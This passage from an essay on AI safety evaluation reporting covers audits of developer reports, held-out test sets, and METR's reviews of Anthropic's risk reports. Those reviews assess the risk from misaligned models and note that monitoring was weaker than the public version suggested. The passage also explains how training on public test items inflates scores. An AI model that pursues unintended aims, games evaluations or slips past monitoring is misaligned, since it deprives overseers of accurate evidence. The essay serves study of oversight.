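| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Nobody | Covers only automated benchmarks |
| ISED guidance | Nobody | States principles, with no fixed list of figures to report |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers of high-risk systems on the EU market | No minimum sample size or required margin of error |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | The full model report goes to the AI Office, not to the public |
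| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Nobody, unless a contract or regulator requires it | A proof doesn't show how often deployment inputs are certified |

### What audits of published reports found

In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials. That result is presumably Claude 2's four failures in 328 prompts, which still didn't give the failure rate per response. None of the documents gave the information about related prompts needed to calculate the effective sample size. Exact counts are easy to publish, and Anthropic did so when it reported Gray Swan's two successful queries out of 200 for Claude Fable 5.1.

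*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. Of the 23 criteria in its summary, eight were each fully met by at least one report, and another eight were each partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating what would have disproved the conclusion.

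Individual tests scored lower than this combined total. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but 8 of 22 for another. For their best-documented tests, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19.

One of their examples shows how much a small detail of the test can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's makers later ran a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI did state which version it used, but a reader would have needed to know that the easier version might no longer separate the two models. (The makers published their recommended method only after OpenAI's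 report came out.)

All three authors helped to write STREAM, so they may put more weight on its criteria than other readers would. But two of them scored most tests independently, and the companies had a chance to object. The three reports predate the standard, so their results are a baseline for judging later reports. They were also among the most detailed of their time, so the results probably make the industry as a whole look better than it was.

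Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they described each part of an audit card, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (comprehensively). The average was 0.86. Reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 on the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 on conflicts of interest and payment. Eighteen reports discussed limitations, but only 12 mentioned their assumptions, and none did so comprehensively. So readers are told about a test's limits more often than they are told why its results should apply to real use.

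In the largest audit, Reuel and colleagues applied Evaluation Cards to more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the randomness setting or the prompt format. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation in their scheme. Where a developer and an outside organization had both reported a result, the outside organizations had filled in 16.6% of the fields and the developers none.

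Some of these gaps may be settings that developers published but that the software or its source databases missed. Most of the collection also consists of general benchmarks rather than safety tests. The disagreement between organizations matters more for safety claims. Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one organization. Among groups of results from several organizations, 51.9% differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. A reader who sees a single published score usually can't tell whether another tester would get the same one.

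### Secrecy, length and box-ticking

Developers have good reasons not to publish test prompts. Later models may train on them, which spoils the test, and prompts that contain weapons information or working jailbreaks could help an attacker. But developers can fill in most of the recommended fields without publishing any prompts, including the number of prompts, their source and languages, the failure counts and the judge's error rates.

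When a dataset contains dangerous material, ISED recommends describing how people created and validated it, possibly with synthetic examples. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and including a statement from that body in the public report. Reed and colleagues accepted such statements in place of the details when they scored the reports.

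Held-out sets address the problem of training on the test. The evaluator publishes some of the items, keeps the rest private, and compares a model's scores on the two parts. Suppose a model passes 99% of 1,000 public prompts but only 93% of 300 private ones. If the prompts are independent and the evaluator split them at random, the six-point gap is about four standard errors, so the model probably trained on the public part, since chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. ISED warns that evaluators must withhold a large share of the items, because a developer can use the published ones to generate similar training data. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep the private items. Even then, a company that runs its model on its own computers can record every prompt a tester sends, so the items stay private only if the company agrees not to use them.

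These methods work less well for commercial secrets. A description of a test set can leave out the dangerous parts and still be useful, but a company may think the result itself would help its competitors.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has 186 pages, and few buyers will read that much before choosing a chatbot. A short claim can still state the most important condition, as in the pharmacy example, with the full record available to anyone who wants to check it. Reuel and colleagues present the same evidence in separate views for researchers and policymakers, and they interviewed people in both groups while developing the system. The experiment with procurement staff proposed earlier could help show whether the shorter view leads to better decisions.

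The box-ticking objection is harder to answer. Staufer and colleagues scored the reporting, not the test, so a report that openly stated and justified having no review process would get full marks for that part of the card. A developer could therefore score well by honestly describing a poor test. ISED warns that overly rigid formats can encourage gaming. Reuel and colleagues add that earlier checklists took a lot of effort, duplicated work and never became widely used, which is why their system accepts partly completed records.

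But if every field is optional, a developer can leave out the unfavourable ones. A reasonable compromise is to require a short list of checkable facts, such as counts, versions, subgroup results and known omissions, and to accept "not measured" as an answer. The linking assumption can't be handled as a checkable fact, because someone has to judge whether the argument for it is sound. Reed and colleagues found that even STREAM's more concrete criteria required some subjective judgement.

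### What METR learned from a private report

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that third parties get secure access to non-public information so they can verify developers' safety claims. Anthropic's August risk report is a useful test case because METR, a nonprofit evaluator, read a more complete version than the public did.

Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld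 from the public version, they also thought its monitoring of models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

How long the claim holds depends on why the risk is low. If safeguards keep it low, the claim may still hold for a somewhat more capable model, but if it is low because the models can't yet do much damage, the claim is in doubt with each new model. Readers of the public version had less of the evidence needed to tell which reason applied.

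Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the conclusions did not change during its checks.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic said in its public report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

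The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it hid how close the estimate was to two. That mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but said the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 edition and drew on non-public material, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk.

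### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) points out, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

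In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Nothing was redacted from the earlier review, which was based on much less access. More access can therefore improve the evaluators' judgement while leaving the public with less of the evidence behind it.

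METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any finding depended significantly on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a similar statement that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. Such statements let readers distinguish conclusions that rest on published evidence from those they have to take on trust. A company has no comparable duty to disclose that it left an unfavourable test out of its own system card.

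These arrangements depend on the companies' continued consent. Anthropic says it has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the FRONTIER Act, a bill on independent evaluation and reporting introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

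An assessor with full access can check whether a company's data support its general conclusion, but a customer like the pharmacy still needs published results for each language.
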